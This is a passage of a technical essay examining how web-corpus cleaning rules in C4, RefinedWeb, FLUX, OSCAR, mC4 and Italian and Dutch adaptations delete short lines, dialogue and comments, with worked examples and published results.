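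Repeated text wastes training time and makes a model more likely to recite it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages ten times less often. Without deduplication, more than 1% of the models' unprompted output was copied word for word from the training data. This is a strong reason to deduplicate, but the paper's methods look for long repeated strings and near-identical documents, so its results don't show that deleting a six-word question usefully reduces memorisation.

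The same paper found a 61-word sentence that occurred over 60,000 times in C4. A rule that compares whole lines can miss such a sentence when the rest of the line varies, though it reliably finds a short reply on its own line.

CCNet, like C4, deletes repeated lines before detecting the language, because English menus and cookie notices mislead the detector on pages in other languages. This order helped CCNet find more pages in languages with little text on the web.

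Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Line-Level Filtering for the Pretraining Corpora of LLMs*, tested line deduplication without most other cleaning. They trained models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of WET text, twice for each setting. Their basic version deletes every copy of a line that occurs in two or more documents in a set of about 20 million. This left 28% of the English tokens. A second version also considers the surrounding lines, and can keep up to three repeated lines in a row if they stand between runs of unique lines.

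| English training text | Average of seven multiple-choice tests | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| language check only | 46.6 | 7.3 |
| every repeated line deleted | 51.3 | 0.1 |
| some repeated lines kept in context | 52.4 | 14.9 |

Deleting repeated lines clearly improved the model's scores on multiple-choice tests, but it got almost no answers right on SQuAD, where it has to write out the answer. The deleted lines included useful ones such as "You will need:", which introduced a list and occurred in 1,316 documents.

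The SQuAD result needs some caution because all three scores are low, as expected from small models, and in Korean the same deletion raised the equivalent score from 0.2 to 6.5. The second version also deletes unique lines that stand alone, so it changes two things. Its better scores can't come from having more text, because it kept fewer tokens than the basic version. It could keep a stock question that falls between unique lines of dialogue, but Park and colleagues did not measure dialogue.

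Wang and colleagues compared keeping one copy of a repeated line with keeping several. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and removed near-identical documents. Of the remaining text, measured by length, 54.2% was in lines that occurred once, 21.8% in lines that occurred two to four times, and 11.1% in lines that occurred more than 20 times. The most frequent lines were mainly templates and notices, while the rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Keeping only one copy of each line deletes between half and three quarters of the text in lines that occur two to four times.

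They then trained the same model on each version and averaged its scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With no deduplication below the document level, the average was 51.51. Keeping one copy of each repeated piece raised it to 52.14, and keeping more copies of short or rare pieces raised it to 52.90. The differences are small, but they suggest that line deduplication can still help after whole-document deduplication, and that keeping only one copy removes more than it should.

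### Lines or whole documents

Corpus builders can avoid the problem by comparing whole documents. The usual method is MinHash, which gives each document a short signature based on its word sequences, so a program can find near-identical documents without comparing every pair. Two interviews that share a stock question aren't near-identical, so both keep the question.

The *Dolma* (2024) pipeline removed repeated URLs and identical documents, then deleted repeated paragraphs, which made up 18.7% of all paragraphs, including empty ones. One example is the byline under all the articles by one author. The designers put this step last because deleting paragraphs could disrupt the analysis of a page's content. FineWeb's designers tried several ways of keeping one copy of each line across the whole corpus, and Wang and colleagues report that all of them did worse than running MinHash separately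 on each crawl.

Two large multilingual corpora from 2025 deduplicate whole documents. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records the group's size, so that the designers can later repeat some documents in training. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) also keeps one document per group, within each crawl, and changes the text of the kept documents only to repair the character encoding. *LSHBloom* lists Olmo 3, the model trained on Dolma 3, among those whose developers used MinHash. This doesn't rule out a finer deduplication step as well, since the list also includes Llama 3, whose developers used both.

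The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes another pipeline that deletes text inside documents. It applies MinHash to tens of billions of documents, then searches for repeated strings of any length, with an option to keep one occurrence. The search doesn't depend on line breaks, so whether it could delete short replies depends on the length of the strings it removes.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that protects short lines in two ways. It joins any text under 32 characters to what follows before counting copies, and it deletes a run of repeated text only if the run has at least 100 characters. "What do you mean by that?" has 25 characters, so the method would count the question together with the reply to it, and would delete the pair only as part of a longer repeated passage.

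## RefinedWeb: deleting counters, capitals and one-word lines

RefinedWeb is an English web corpus of about five trillion tokens, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built for its Falcon language models. Its line rules delete counters such as "3 likes", lines in capitals, lines of digits and lines of a single word. If the flagged lines hold more than 5% of a page's words, the whole page is discarded. The rules don't compare pages with one another, and they ignore end punctuation, so most comments and captions without a full stop, which C4 deletes, are kept. One-word answers and one-word speakers' names are deleted, and a page with many of them is discarded.

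In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) trained on web pages alone to test the common belief that a good model also needs curated text, such as books, scientific papers and social media conversations. To keep curated sources out of the test, they blocked sites that curated corpora usually draw on, including Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the logs of Ubuntu's chat channels. Their blocklist of unwanted sites also has an online chat category with 244 entries. RefinedWeb therefore excluded many of the places where people talk online from the start, and most of its conversation has to come from other pages, such as news reports, blogs, stories and smaller forums.

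### What the extractor passes on

Penedo and colleagues found too many menus and advertisements in WET text, so they started from the HTML and used trafilatura, which is designed to extract only a page's main content. They chose it because a 2019 benchmark by Lopukhin ranked it best among the non-commercial tools for blog posts and news articles. That benchmark scored tools on the body of the article, so returning the comments below it as well presumably didn't raise a tool's score.

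Trafilatura has a setting to keep or drop reader comments. Penedo and colleagues don't give their setting for comments or captions. If they dropped comments, most were gone before the line rules ran.

The extractor jusText, which *The Pile* used, filters by stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), while trafilatura and resiliparse don't, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). Many captions and one-word replies contain as few stop words as a menu does, so this filter can remove them too. jusText also classifies short blocks partly by their neighbours, so a brief reply between two long paragraphs is more likely to be kept than a brief comment at the foot of the page.

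How much text depends on this choice is unclear. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran several extractors over the same 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse returned 54.6 billion tokens of English, 54% more than trafilatura's 35.5 billion. The *DataComp-LM* comparison found a difference of about 10%. Neither team sorted the extra text into comments, captions and menus. In FLUX, a small model trained on trafilatura's text averaged 43.3 over nine multiple-choice tests, against 40.9 with resiliparse's, so probably much of the extra text was boilerplate.

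In the *Blu-WERP* comparison, jusText scored 44.74, trafilatura 44.29 and resiliparse 44.02, while WET text scored 40.57. The scores of the three tools that read the HTML are too close to show which is best, and a builder who looks only at scores has little reason to ask what each tool does with comments.

After extraction, Penedo and colleagues also removed every web address from the text. If a comment consists only of "see" followed by a link to another page, this leaves the one-word line "see".

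### The rules

Even with trafilatura, counters and navigation buttons remained between the paragraphs. Penedo and colleagues looked through the data and wrote rules for the lines they wanted to remove:

| The line | What happens |
|---|---|
| is mainly in capitals | the line goes |
| contains only digits | the line goes |
| is a counter, such as "3 likes" | the line goes |
| has one word | the line goes |
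| has at most ten words and starts with a phrase such as "sign-in" | the pipeline edits the line |
| has at most ten words and ends with a phrase such as "Read more..." | the pipeline edits the line |
| has at most ten words and contains a phrase such as "items in cart" | the pipeline edits the line |

If F is the number of words in flagged lines and W the number of words on the page, the gate discards the page when

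F / W > 0.05.

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text describes the gate slightly differently, as a limit on how much of the document the corrections remove. The two versions can give different results when a line is edited. Suppose a page of 150 words contains the line "The ferry will not run again before Friday. Read more..." The edit presumably removes two words, or 1.3% of the page, but the appendix's version counts all ten words in the flagged line, or 6.7%. Only the appendix's version would remove the page.

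For dialogue, the one-word rule matters most. Consider an invented exchange:

> "Did you see the boat leave?"
> "No."
> "Then who told you it had gone?"

The rule deletes the middle line, so the remaining text reads as one person asking two questions. In a hearing transcript, the cleaned text can be the same whether the witness answered "Yes." or "No."

C4's minimum of three or five words removes one-word answers too, but RefinedWeb keeps replies of two words or more, whether their quotation marks are straight or curly. Unlike C4, it has no rule that removes a stock reply because it occurs on other pages. Its last step removes near-identical documents and then deletes repeated strings of more than 50 tokens, so "What do you mean by that?" stays unless it is part of a longer repeated passage.

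The capitals rule mainly catches headings and buttons, but it also catches shouted speech, comments typed in all capitals, and speakers' names in many scripts. The digits rule adds little to the one-word rule, because a number without spaces is a single word.

### The sample page

Three lines of the ferry story break a rule. Line 5, "Nobody?", has one word. Line 9, "3 comments", is a counter, and line 11, "SAME HERE", is in capitals. Together they contain 5 of the page's 89 words, or 5.6%, so the gate discards the entire page.

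Without line 11, the page has 87 words, and the two remaining flagged lines hold 3 of them, or 3.4%. The page stays and loses only "Nobody?" and the counter. The result therefore depends on what the readers wrote and on whether the extractor passed their comments on:

| Text that reaches the rules | Words | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all twelve lines | 89 | 5 (5.6%) | the page goes |
| everything except "SAME HERE" | 87 | 3 (3.4%) | 84 words stay |
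| lines 1 to 8, with no comments or counter | 72 | 1 (1.4%) | 71 words stay |

If the crawler had visited the page before somebody posted "SAME HERE", the corpus would contain the article, the caption and two comments. An extractor that drops comments would also have kept the article in the corpus.

C4, with its three-word minimum, cuts the same page to 54 words, whereas RefinedWeb either keeps almost all of a page or discards it. This is an advantage of the gate, because a page that survives has lost at most 5% of its words to these rules.

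The limit on flagged words affects short pages most. Five flagged words are too many on a page of 89 words but acceptable on a page of 100, and a news report of 1,000 words can contain 50 without being removed.

### Speakers' names and comment threads

Suppose a script puts each speaker's name on its own line above the speech, as in the scene with Mara and Tom. Each name has one word, and the speeches have n words on average. Then one word in every n + 1 is in a flagged line, and the gate discards the page if

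1 / (n + 1) > 1/20, which means n < 19.

If speeches average 18 words or fewer, the names make up at least 5.3% of the text and the filter deletes the whole script. At 19 words or more, the names make up at most 5%, so the filter keeps the script but removes every name. In the scene with Mara and Tom, the names are 4 of 24 words, or about 17%, so a full play with speeches that short would be far over the limit.

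A comment thread has the same layout. Many sites print the commenter's username, the time and a counter on separate lines around each comment. If every speech or comment has n unflagged words and comes with f flagged words, RefinedWeb discards the page when f / (n + f) > 1/20, or n < 19f.

| Lines printed with each speech or comment | f | The page goes if the average length is below |
|---|---|---|
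| a one-word name: Mara | 1 | 19 words |
| a two-word name in capitals: ANA RUIZ | 2 | 38 words |
| a one-word username and a time: 14:32 | 2 | 38 words |
| a one-word username, a time and "3 likes" | 4 | 76 words |
| a two-word name in ordinary letters: Ana Ruiz | 0 | no limit |

Comments rarely average 76 words, so a thread with these additions would usually be removed if the extractor kept them, and a long article could be removed with it. Suppose a 600-word news report has comments of 15 words each, and each comment's username, time and like counter add four words in flagged lines. With nine comments, 36 of the page's 771 words are in flagged lines (4.7%), and the filter keeps the page. With ten, 40 of 790 are (5.1%), and the filter removes the whole page, including the news report.

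When such a page does survive, it loses the usernames and times, so the commenters run together as Mara and Tom did.

Before applying the line rules, Penedo and colleagues discarded pages with too many repeated lines, using tests from MassiveText, the training corpus of the Gopher model. They don't give their limits, but Gowtham and colleagues use the same family of tests and allow at most 30% repeated lines. If a script for two speakers puts each name and each speech on its own line, six speeches take up twelve lines, and four of those (33%) are repeated names. Under a 30% limit, a script that long or longer would be discarded before it reached the line rules.

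Scripts with longer speeches can pass, because names are at most a quarter of the lines if each speech has three paragraphs. An interview with long answers could therefore pass the repetition filter, stay below the 5% gate, and then lose both speakers' names. All of this follows from the published rules, but nobody appears to have counted how many scripts or threads either filter removed.

### How much went, and whether it helped

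In the text of their paper, Penedo and colleagues report that the repetition filter, the other document-level tests, and the line rules with their gate together removed about half of the documents that had passed extraction and language detection. The line rules' share of that loss can't be worked out from the combined figure.

The RefinedWeb paper tested whether filtering helped by training models with one billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and comparing their average accuracy on six tests. It also applied its filters to existing corpora.

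| Corpus | Before filtering | After filtering | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 52.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 56.2% | 16.4% |
| *The Pile* | 53.4% | 54.2% | 27.1% |

The filters improved the scores in all three cases, but accuracy fell from 52.7% to 52.3% in another test, on a 2022 version of the multilingual web corpus OSCAR. Penedo and colleagues concluded that filtering rules may need tuning for each source, whereas deduplication helped consistently.

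*RefinedWeb* reports that its limits on line length and character ratios had to be adjusted for *The Pile* because they would otherwise have removed books and code. It doesn't explain why the books would have failed. Dialogue is one possible reason, since it gives a novel many short lines, but tables of contents and verse have short lines too. Either way, the designers had seen that rules written for web pages could remove good text from other sources.

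As with C4, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the line rules. Penedo and colleagues explain that single components are hard to test because the effect of each may be too small to show up in the scores.

One of RefinedWeb's deduplication experiments is relevant to the 5% gate, though it concerns a different kind of deletion. The experiment compared cutting long repeated passages out of each page with discarding any page that was more than 20% repeated text. Without a prior search for near-identical documents, cutting gave an average score of 47.24 and discarding gave 47.97. RefinedWeb describes discarding as probably slightly better, but uses cutting because discarding would have left it short of five trillion tokens. The result gives some support to the idea that a page with too much to remove may not be worth repairing. The experiment did not test whether 5% is the right limit,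 or whether a page full of short replies is damaged in the same way as a page full of copied text.

### Why they avoided a classifier

A learned filter could in principle distinguish "Yes." in an interview from "Home" in a menu, but Penedo and colleagues deliberately avoided learned filters except for detecting the language. They called this "neutral filtering" and cited Dodge and colleagues' work on C4 and research showing that attempts to remove toxic text can discard too much writing by or about minorities.

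This is a serious reason, because a classifier reproduces the preferences in its training examples and its mistakes are hard to predict. With a rule against one-word lines, anyone can read the rule and work out what it will delete, as in the calculations above.

These simple rules ignore meaning, which avoids one source of bias, but they favour continuous prose. A play may have hundreds of one-word lines, far more than an essay, and people type in capitals more often in comment boxes than in reports.

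Penedo and colleagues checked their blocklist of 4.6 million domains for mistakes, but they report no similar check of the line rules. They ran the list over 832 million pages, got 6.04 million matches, and inspected every domain with more than 4,000. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, mostly sites such as blogging platforms and pop-culture news, but they accounted for a significant portion of the pages it caught.

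### What outsiders can't check

Albalak and colleagues point out that the published rules are incomplete. Penedo and colleagues don't say what share of a line must be capitals for it to count as "mainly" capitals, don't define a counter, and give only examples of the phrases that trigger an edit.

These gaps can affect whether a line or a whole page is removed. If "mainly" means more than half, the line "NO, I said NO." is removed when only letters are counted, since 5 of its 9 letters are capitals, but not when spaces and punctuation are included, since it has 14 characters. The calculation for the sample page assumes that the counter rule covers comment counts as well as like counts. If it doesn't, the flagged words fall from 5 to 3 of 89, and the ferry story stays in the corpus.

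The software isn't public, according to the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. The Institute released about a tenth of the corpus, 600 billion tokens, but didn't keep the intermediate versions from the final production run. The datasheet also mentions downloading WET files, although the main text explains why the pipeline uses WARC.

In the datasheet, the answer to whether any information is missing from individual instances (here, single documents) is "No." That may be correct if the question is about empty data fields, and the datasheet mentions "line-wise corrections" elsewhere. But a reader who checked only that answer wouldn't learn that an interview in the corpus may be missing its shortest replies.

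Each released document comes with its web address and its origin in Common Crawl, so a researcher can partly check it against the original HTML. But the missing lines would include everything trafilatura left out as well as what the line rules deleted. To separate the two, the researcher would have to run trafilatura again with the version and settings used for RefinedWeb.

### The rules in DCLM

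Other teams that copied the rules had to fill the gaps themselves. TxT360, another large web corpus, also uses rules of this kind. Gowtham and colleagues describe the filters of DCLM, the corpus from *DataComp-LM*, as RefinedWeb-style, but DCLM's text is extracted with resiliparse. The same kind of line rule therefore works on different input in the two corpora. If resiliparse keeps more counters, usernames and times, a page with the same article is more likely to exceed a 5% limit.

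The dataset card for *DCLM-baseline*, the released corpus of 3 billion documents, lists a field called `previous_word_count`. The name suggests the number of words on a page before some cleaning step, which a removal gate needs. If so, DCLM published a count that RefinedWeb didn't, and anyone could subtract the length of the final text from it to see how many words each surviving page had lost. Some of the difference might come from deleting repeated paragraphs, and the count alone couldn't show whether the missing words were menus or speech. The release wouldn't include the pages that the gate discarded.

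### FLUX: eleven kinds of line

FLUX, a cleaning pipeline from March 2026, is much more explicit. Gowtham and colleagues publish eleven classes of line rule. The first five are close to RefinedWeb's, and the other six are new.

| Class | FLUX deletes a line if it |
|---|---|
| short lines | has fewer than 2 words |
| capitals | has capitals in more than 50% of its characters |
| digits | has digits in more than 99.9999% of its characters |
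| counters | matches a number with a word such as "likes", "comments" or "views" |
| stock phrases | has at most 10 words and matches a phrase such as "Read more" |
| program code | starts with a code pattern, such as "var" or "let" |
| navigation | has two or more segments separated by signs such as ">" or "/" |
| cookie notices | contains a cookie-consent phrase |
| social prompts | starts with a prompt such as "Follow us" |
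| form labels | consists of a label such as "Username" or "Submit" |
| dates | contains only a date or time |

RefinedWeb edits lines that contain stock phrases, whereas the table in FLUX presents all eleven of its classes as reasons to delete a line. However, the table calls the class for stock phrases "substring modifiers", which suggests that FLUX may edit these lines too.

After the line rules, FLUX compares the number of words before and after cleaning, and rejects the page if it has lost more than 5%:

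(words before − words after) / words before > 0.05.

This settles the ambiguity in RefinedWeb, since only words that the cleaning really removed count towards the limit.

The more exact rules give the same result on the sample page. "Nobody?" has one word, "3 comments" matches the counter pattern, and "SAME HERE" has 8 capitals in 9 characters. FLUX removes 5 of the page's 89 words, and the page fails the gate.

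Some transcripts put the speaker's name in capitals on the same line as the speech, which protects the name from the one-word rule but can trigger the capitals rule. "MARA: No." has capitals in 5 of its 9 characters, or 56%, so FLUX deletes the entire line, while the longer "MARA: Never again." stays. Short answers are therefore at risk even when the transcript names the speaker.

Some of the new rules could catch ordinary writing, depending on how the code matches the patterns. A comment that starts "let me know when it runs again" begins with "let", which is also a common programming command. A caption with the photographer's name after a slash has two segments, like a navigation path. In a script without quotation marks, "Follow us to the harbour." begins like a request for followers on social media. The published table gives examples of the patterns but not the full code, so these are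 risks to check for rather than known errors.

Gowtham and colleagues also count what the rules removed from 10,000 crawl files. They report separate figures for each type of line rule, which is rare.

| Rule | Tokens removed | Share of all tokens removed by line rules |
|---|---|---|
| short lines | 579.5 million | 42.7% |
| capitals | 347.9 million | 25.6% |
| cookie notices | 75.2 million | 5.5% |
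| navigation | 41.5 million | 3.1% |
| social prompts | 34.3 million | 2.5% |
| counters | 4.9 million | 0.4% |
| dates | 3.8 million | 0.3% |

(The shares are calculated from the published total of 1.36 billion tokens, which evidently includes rules without a separate count.)

The rules for short lines and capitals account for about two thirds of the deleted text, and they are also the rules most likely to affect speakers' names and replies. Counters, Penedo and colleagues' main example of an undesirable line, make up less than half a percent. Most of the one-word lines may well be menu entries, and the total may include blank lines, which also have fewer than two words. But these figures suggest that any hand-labelled sample of deleted text should start with the one-word lines.

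The gate, which rejects whole documents, removed more than twice as much text as the line rules removed directly. It rejected 6.5 million documents, about 15% of those that reached it, containing 2.99 billion tokens. The rejected documents averaged about 460 tokens, compared with about 990 for those that stayed. These averages are rough because the token counts in the published table don't add up exactly, but the difference is large and fits the expectation that the gate mostly removes shorter pages.

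This is slightly at odds with the stated design of FLUX, which is to delete bad lines wherever possible and keep the rest of the document. Gowtham and colleagues justify the gate as protection against pages too contaminated to give coherent text. That argument is convincing for a page that was 30% buttons, but weaker when only 6% is flagged, especially if the flagged lines are speakers' names in a play.

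They also trained small models, with 530 million parameters, on four versions of the data:

| Version | Tokens left after deduplication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| address and language filters only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| with document-level filters added | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| with core line rules, the gate and another document-level filter added | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| with six more line rules, but without the bad-words list | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

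The third version scores 0.44 points higher than the second, but it adds three things at once. Its score also comes from a single training run, and Gowtham and colleagues do not estimate how much scores vary between runs. The line rules may have helped, but a difference of this size could easily have another cause.

The last step is harder to interpret. Gowtham and colleagues argue that FLUX gains text because it handles noise line by line and no longer uses C4's list of bad words to reject whole documents. Adding six rules for deleting lines can't increase the amount of text, so the extra 6.2 billion tokens must come mainly from dropping the list. None of the eleven classes checks for offensive words in its place. The result is therefore better evidence against the bad-words list than for the new line rules. It also doesn't show whether a version without the gate, or with an exception for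 one-word lines between longer ones, would have scored just as well.

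## OSCAR, mC4 and the same rules in other languages

C4's rule depends on English punctuation, so corpus builders can't apply it unchanged to French or Japanese. Two large multilingual corpora filter by line length instead. OSCAR, from the French research institute Inria, at first deleted short lines anywhere on a page. Since 2022 it has deleted them only at the top and bottom, so dialogue that falls between two long paragraphs can survive. mC4, Google's multilingual version of C4, keeps a page only if it has at least three long lines. Later projects for Italian, Dutch and German brought back line or sentence rules, some of which again remove speech because of the character it ends with.

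### OSCAR's move from lines to documents

The 2019 and 2021 versions of OSCAR identified the language of each line separately. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) explains that a "document" in those versions was a run of neighbouring lines in the same language. This kept pages in one language more or less together but broke up pages in several languages. If a French report quoted a long statement in English, the statement would have gone to the English corpus and the report to the French one.

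The 2022 version, OSCAR 22.01, assigns a language to each document as a whole, which keeps such quotations beside the text that introduces them. Smaller languages lost text as a result. The corpus for Alemannic German, a group of dialects spoken mainly in Switzerland and south-western Germany, shrank from 7 MB to 360 KB, because a page with mostly German lines now counts as German. The German corpus contains about 30 MB of lines that the detector labelled Alemannic. Some may be detection errors and others dialect on German pages.

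Abadji and colleagues also stopped deleting repeated lines, except in a separate English version. They feared that deduplication would alter song lyrics and make forum discussions senseless where several people gave identical responses. They describe this damage only as a possibility and don't count any affected discussions. Few other corpus builders have mentioned conversation as a reason to drop a line rule.

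### Short lines at the head and tail

OSCAR 22.01 still treats lines under 100 characters as suspect, but removes them only in unbroken runs at the beginning or end of a document. If ℓₐ is the first line with at least 100 characters and ℓ_b the last, the rule keeps

x′ = (ℓₐ, ℓₐ₊₁, …, ℓ_b),

including every short line in between. If no line is long enough, nothing is left.

The paper's example page has four short lines at the top, such as "Home" and "Login", then four long paragraphs, then three short lines at the bottom. The rule keeps only the four paragraphs. Deleting every short line would have given the same result, so the example doesn't show what the new rule adds.

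The next table uses an invented page with a short dialogue in the middle. It assumes the old rule had the same 100-character limit. The last column shows what the new rule does if the site adds a long cookie notice above the menu and a long copyright statement below the footer.

| Text | Characters | Old rule | New rule | New rule, long notices added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home / News / Contact (three lines) | 4 to 7 each | go | go | stay |
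| The ferry had been gone for an hour when Mara reached the harbour, with two bags and a ticket for the evening crossing. | 119 | stays | stays | stays |
| “Where is the boat?” | 20 | goes | stays | stays |
| “It left an hour ago.” | 22 | goes | stays | stays |
| “You said you would hold it.” | 29 | goes | stays | stays |
| “I said I would try.” | 21 | goes | stays | stays |
| Tom locked the ticket office, put the key in his coat and walked with her up the hill to the only hotel on the island. | 118 | stays | stays | stays |
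| Copyright 2026 / Legal notice (two lines) | 14 and 12 | go | go | stay |

The old rule removes Mara and Tom's conversation but keeps the narration in which she reaches the harbour and he walks her to a hotel. The new rule keeps the conversation too, and still removes the menu and footer.

The last column shows the weakness that Abadji and colleagues admit. If there is one long line at each end of the page, everything between them is kept, including the menu and footer. Cookie notices and copyright statements can easily exceed 100 characters, and they often appear there.

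The rule can also remove speech at the edges of a page. If the story ended with “I said I would try.”, the whole conversation and the footer would form one run of short lines, and the rule would delete both. The same can happen to readers' comments, which usually come after the article. The rule deletes them all if none reaches 100 characters, but if the last one does, it keeps every comment above it, along with the usernames and buttons.

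The rule removes the whole ferry report from the first section. Its longest line has only 82 characters, so the entire page counts as one run of short lines. C4 kept 54 of the report's 89 words.

### When short lines outnumber long ones

A second filter in OSCAR 22.01 sorts a document's lines into a short group and a long group and discards the document if the short group is bigger. Abadji and colleagues added it partly to catch pages where long lines at the edges keep many short lines between them from being removed, a pattern also found in pages of dialogue.

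After the first rule trims the page with Mara and Tom, four short lines and two long ones remain. If the filter compares line counts, it discards the page, including the conversation that the first rule kept. If it compares character counts, it keeps the page, because the long lines have 237 characters and the short ones 92.

The paper calls the filter "count-based", which suggests that it counts lines. But OSCAR also labels documents in which at least half of the lines are short. If the filter had already discarded every document with more short lines than long ones, this label could apply only to exact ties, unless the two count lines differently. The description therefore doesn't make clear what happens to many pages of fiction.

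OSCAR's labels are a gentler way to deal with short lines than deletion. They mark documents that have at most five lines, many short lines, or short lines at the beginning or end, and users decide whether to exclude them. A user who wants dialogue can keep a labelled page, which isn't possible once a rule has deleted the lines. Abadji and colleagues found that unlabelled documents are usually of high quality, but a user who takes only those may still lose much of the dialogue.

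### mC4: three long lines

Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, built mC4 from 71 monthly crawls to train a model in 101 languages. They wanted to stay close to C4, but many languages don't use English end marks. A Chinese sentence, for instance, ends in "。", which is a different character from the English full stop. So they replaced the terminal-punctuation rule with a test of the whole page:

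f(x) = 1 if at least three lines of x have 200 or more characters; otherwise f(x) = 0.

If a page passes, the filter keeps all its short lines, including one-word answers and comments without a full stop. Like C4, mC4 still deletes lines that also appear on other pages, so it can remove stock replies.

In English, 200 characters is about 35 words, which is a long speech in a play and a long comment in most threads. A play of 300 short speeches fails the filter, as does a page of 300 short comments. If the same comments appear under an article with three long paragraphs, the page passes and the filter keeps them all. A novel chapter with hundreds of short replies also passes if it has three long paragraphs of description, as does an interview with five-word questions if three of the answers are long enough.

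mC4 is thus easier on speech than C4 where long narration surrounds it, and harder on pages that consist of little else. The page with Mara and Tom fails because its longest line has 119 characters. The ferry report fails too.

The 200-character limit is also stricter in some languages than in others. *FineWeb2* points out that words have fewer characters on average in Chinese and more in German. A Chinese paragraph therefore needs many more words than a German one to reach the limit, and a spoken reply in Chinese will rarely be that long. Albalak and colleagues report that MADLAD-400, a later multilingual corpus, uses the same test but requires four long lines instead of three.

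Unlike the T5 paper, *mT5* tests this filter separately. Xue and colleagues trained the same model with and without it, fine-tuned both versions on English examples only, and compared them on XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy across the test languages was 81.1% with the filter and 79.1% without it. That two-point difference is substantial, since the other changes they tried, such as shorter training sequences or added Wikipedia text, had effects of 0.4 to 3.5 points.

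On the whole, the result supports removing pages without long lines. It can't show whether the discarded plays and comment threads were useless, because most of the discarded pages were probably lists, menus and shop pages.

### How speech ends in other languages

Rules that check the end of a line treat speech differently across languages. *Mark My Words* (2025) introduces a multilingual punctuation model and includes an evaluation guide under which the judge is to apply each language's own conventions, such as the spaces inside French guillemets (« »), the German style of quotation marks and the Spanish use of dashes.

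The table gives the sentence "We waited all night." in five common styles, and shows what C4's English end marks would do with it.

| Language and style | Example | Last character | English end-mark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, guillemets | « Nous avons attendu toute la nuit. » | » | goes |
| Spanish, opening dash | —Esperamos toda la noche. | . | stays |
| Japanese, corner brackets | 「一晩中待っていました」 | 」 | goes |
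| German, low and high marks | „Wir haben die ganze Nacht gewartet.“ | “ | goes |
| Dutch, single marks | ‘We hebben de hele nacht gewacht.’ | ’ | goes |

The Spanish line survives because its speech opens with a dash and has no closing mark, so the line ends in a full stop. A Spanish novel would keep more of its dialogue under C4's rule than an English novel with curly quotation marks. French publishers use both guillemets and opening dashes, so the rule could remove much more dialogue from one edition of a French novel than from another.

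The Japanese line would also fail C4's minimum word count. C4's code counts words by looking for spaces, and Japanese has none between words, so the whole line counts as one word. Japanese narration would fail for the same reason, and also because it ends in "。". C4's rules would therefore remove both speech and narration. This would at least be easy to notice, because hardly any Japanese text would be left.

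Neither OSCAR nor mC4 checks a line's last character, so both accept all five endings. But all five lines are much shorter than 100 characters, so whether they are kept depends on the longer lines around them.

### Italian: checking sentences instead of lines

Sarti and Nissim (2022), in *IT5*, thought mC4 had given up too much by leaving out the punctuation test. They cite an audit that found that 16% of a sample of mC4 had the wrong language label and 11% had no linguistic content. To train Italian models, they cleaned the Italian part of mC4 again with software based on C4's pipeline.

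Their version splits each document into sentences and removes any sentence that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in standard Italian punctuation. It also removes sentences with words from a bad-words list, JavaScript strings, or privacy and cookie notices. It then rejoins the remaining sentences.

Working by sentence can limit the damage. If one sentence in a paragraph has a bad word, only that sentence goes, whereas C4 could discard the page. Narration also has a better chance of surviving when the speech after it ends in the wrong character. But the rule can now delete a short answer from the middle of a paragraph, which a line-level rule can't do. Take this invented passage:

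> Hai visto la barca? No. Era già buio.

In English, the line reads "Did you see the boat? No. It was already dark." If the splitter separates the three sentences, the rule removes "No." because it has only one word. The reader learns that it was dark, but not whether anyone saw the boat. C4 would keep the whole line because it has enough words and ends in a full stop.

Sarti and Nissim don't list the end marks they accept, so it isn't clear what happens to a sentence that ends in a closing guillemet. Italian publishers differ in where they put the full stop. A sentence with the full stop after the guillemet («Abbiamo aspettato tutta la notte».) would pass, provided the splitter keeps the two marks together. A sentence with the full stop inside would pass only if the accepted marks include the guillemet.

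After the sentence rules, the pipeline discards documents with fewer than five sentences, and those with fewer than 500 or more than 50,000 characters. The upper limit is about a quarter of C4's. A long hearing transcript or a full-length play on a single page would usually exceed it.

Sarti and Nissim report that the cleaning roughly halved the corpus, leaving about 103 million documents and 41 billion words. They don't give separate figures for each rule, so the share removed because of punctuation is unknown.

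Their Italian models beat multilingual models and earlier systems on six of eight tasks. This is weak evidence for the cleaning rules because the models also differ in size and in the languages they were trained on. One task, rewriting forum messages in a more informal or more formal style, is closer to comment-section writing. When making messages more informal, the middle-sized Italian model scored 0.652 on a measure of word overlap and its multilingual counterpart scored 0.653. The two models were also almost equal at summarising news, so the Italian model's lack of an advantage here doesn't clearly show that losing informal text in cleaning hurt it.

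### Dutch: English end marks on Dutch text

The Dutch adaptation of C4's code keeps all four English end marks. Its developers added Dutch words to the bad-words list and two Dutch phrases to the policy test, "elementen ontbreken" ("elements are missing") and "deze printversie" ("this print version"). But the code still counts sentences with a program trained on English and still rejects lines that end in a single quotation mark.

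This matters because Dutch novels often put speech in single quotation marks. As in English, the script removes a reply with nothing after it but keeps one followed by "zei ze" ("she said"). In a fast exchange, authors usually name the speaker only now and then, so the script would keep a few replies and drop the rest.

Adding one character to the list would have let the script accept the closing single quotation mark. That character is also an apostrophe, so the test would occasionally keep a line that isn't speech, but few menu entries end in one. The developers may not have rechecked the end marks when they translated the rest.

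### German: no end marks, but runs of short lines

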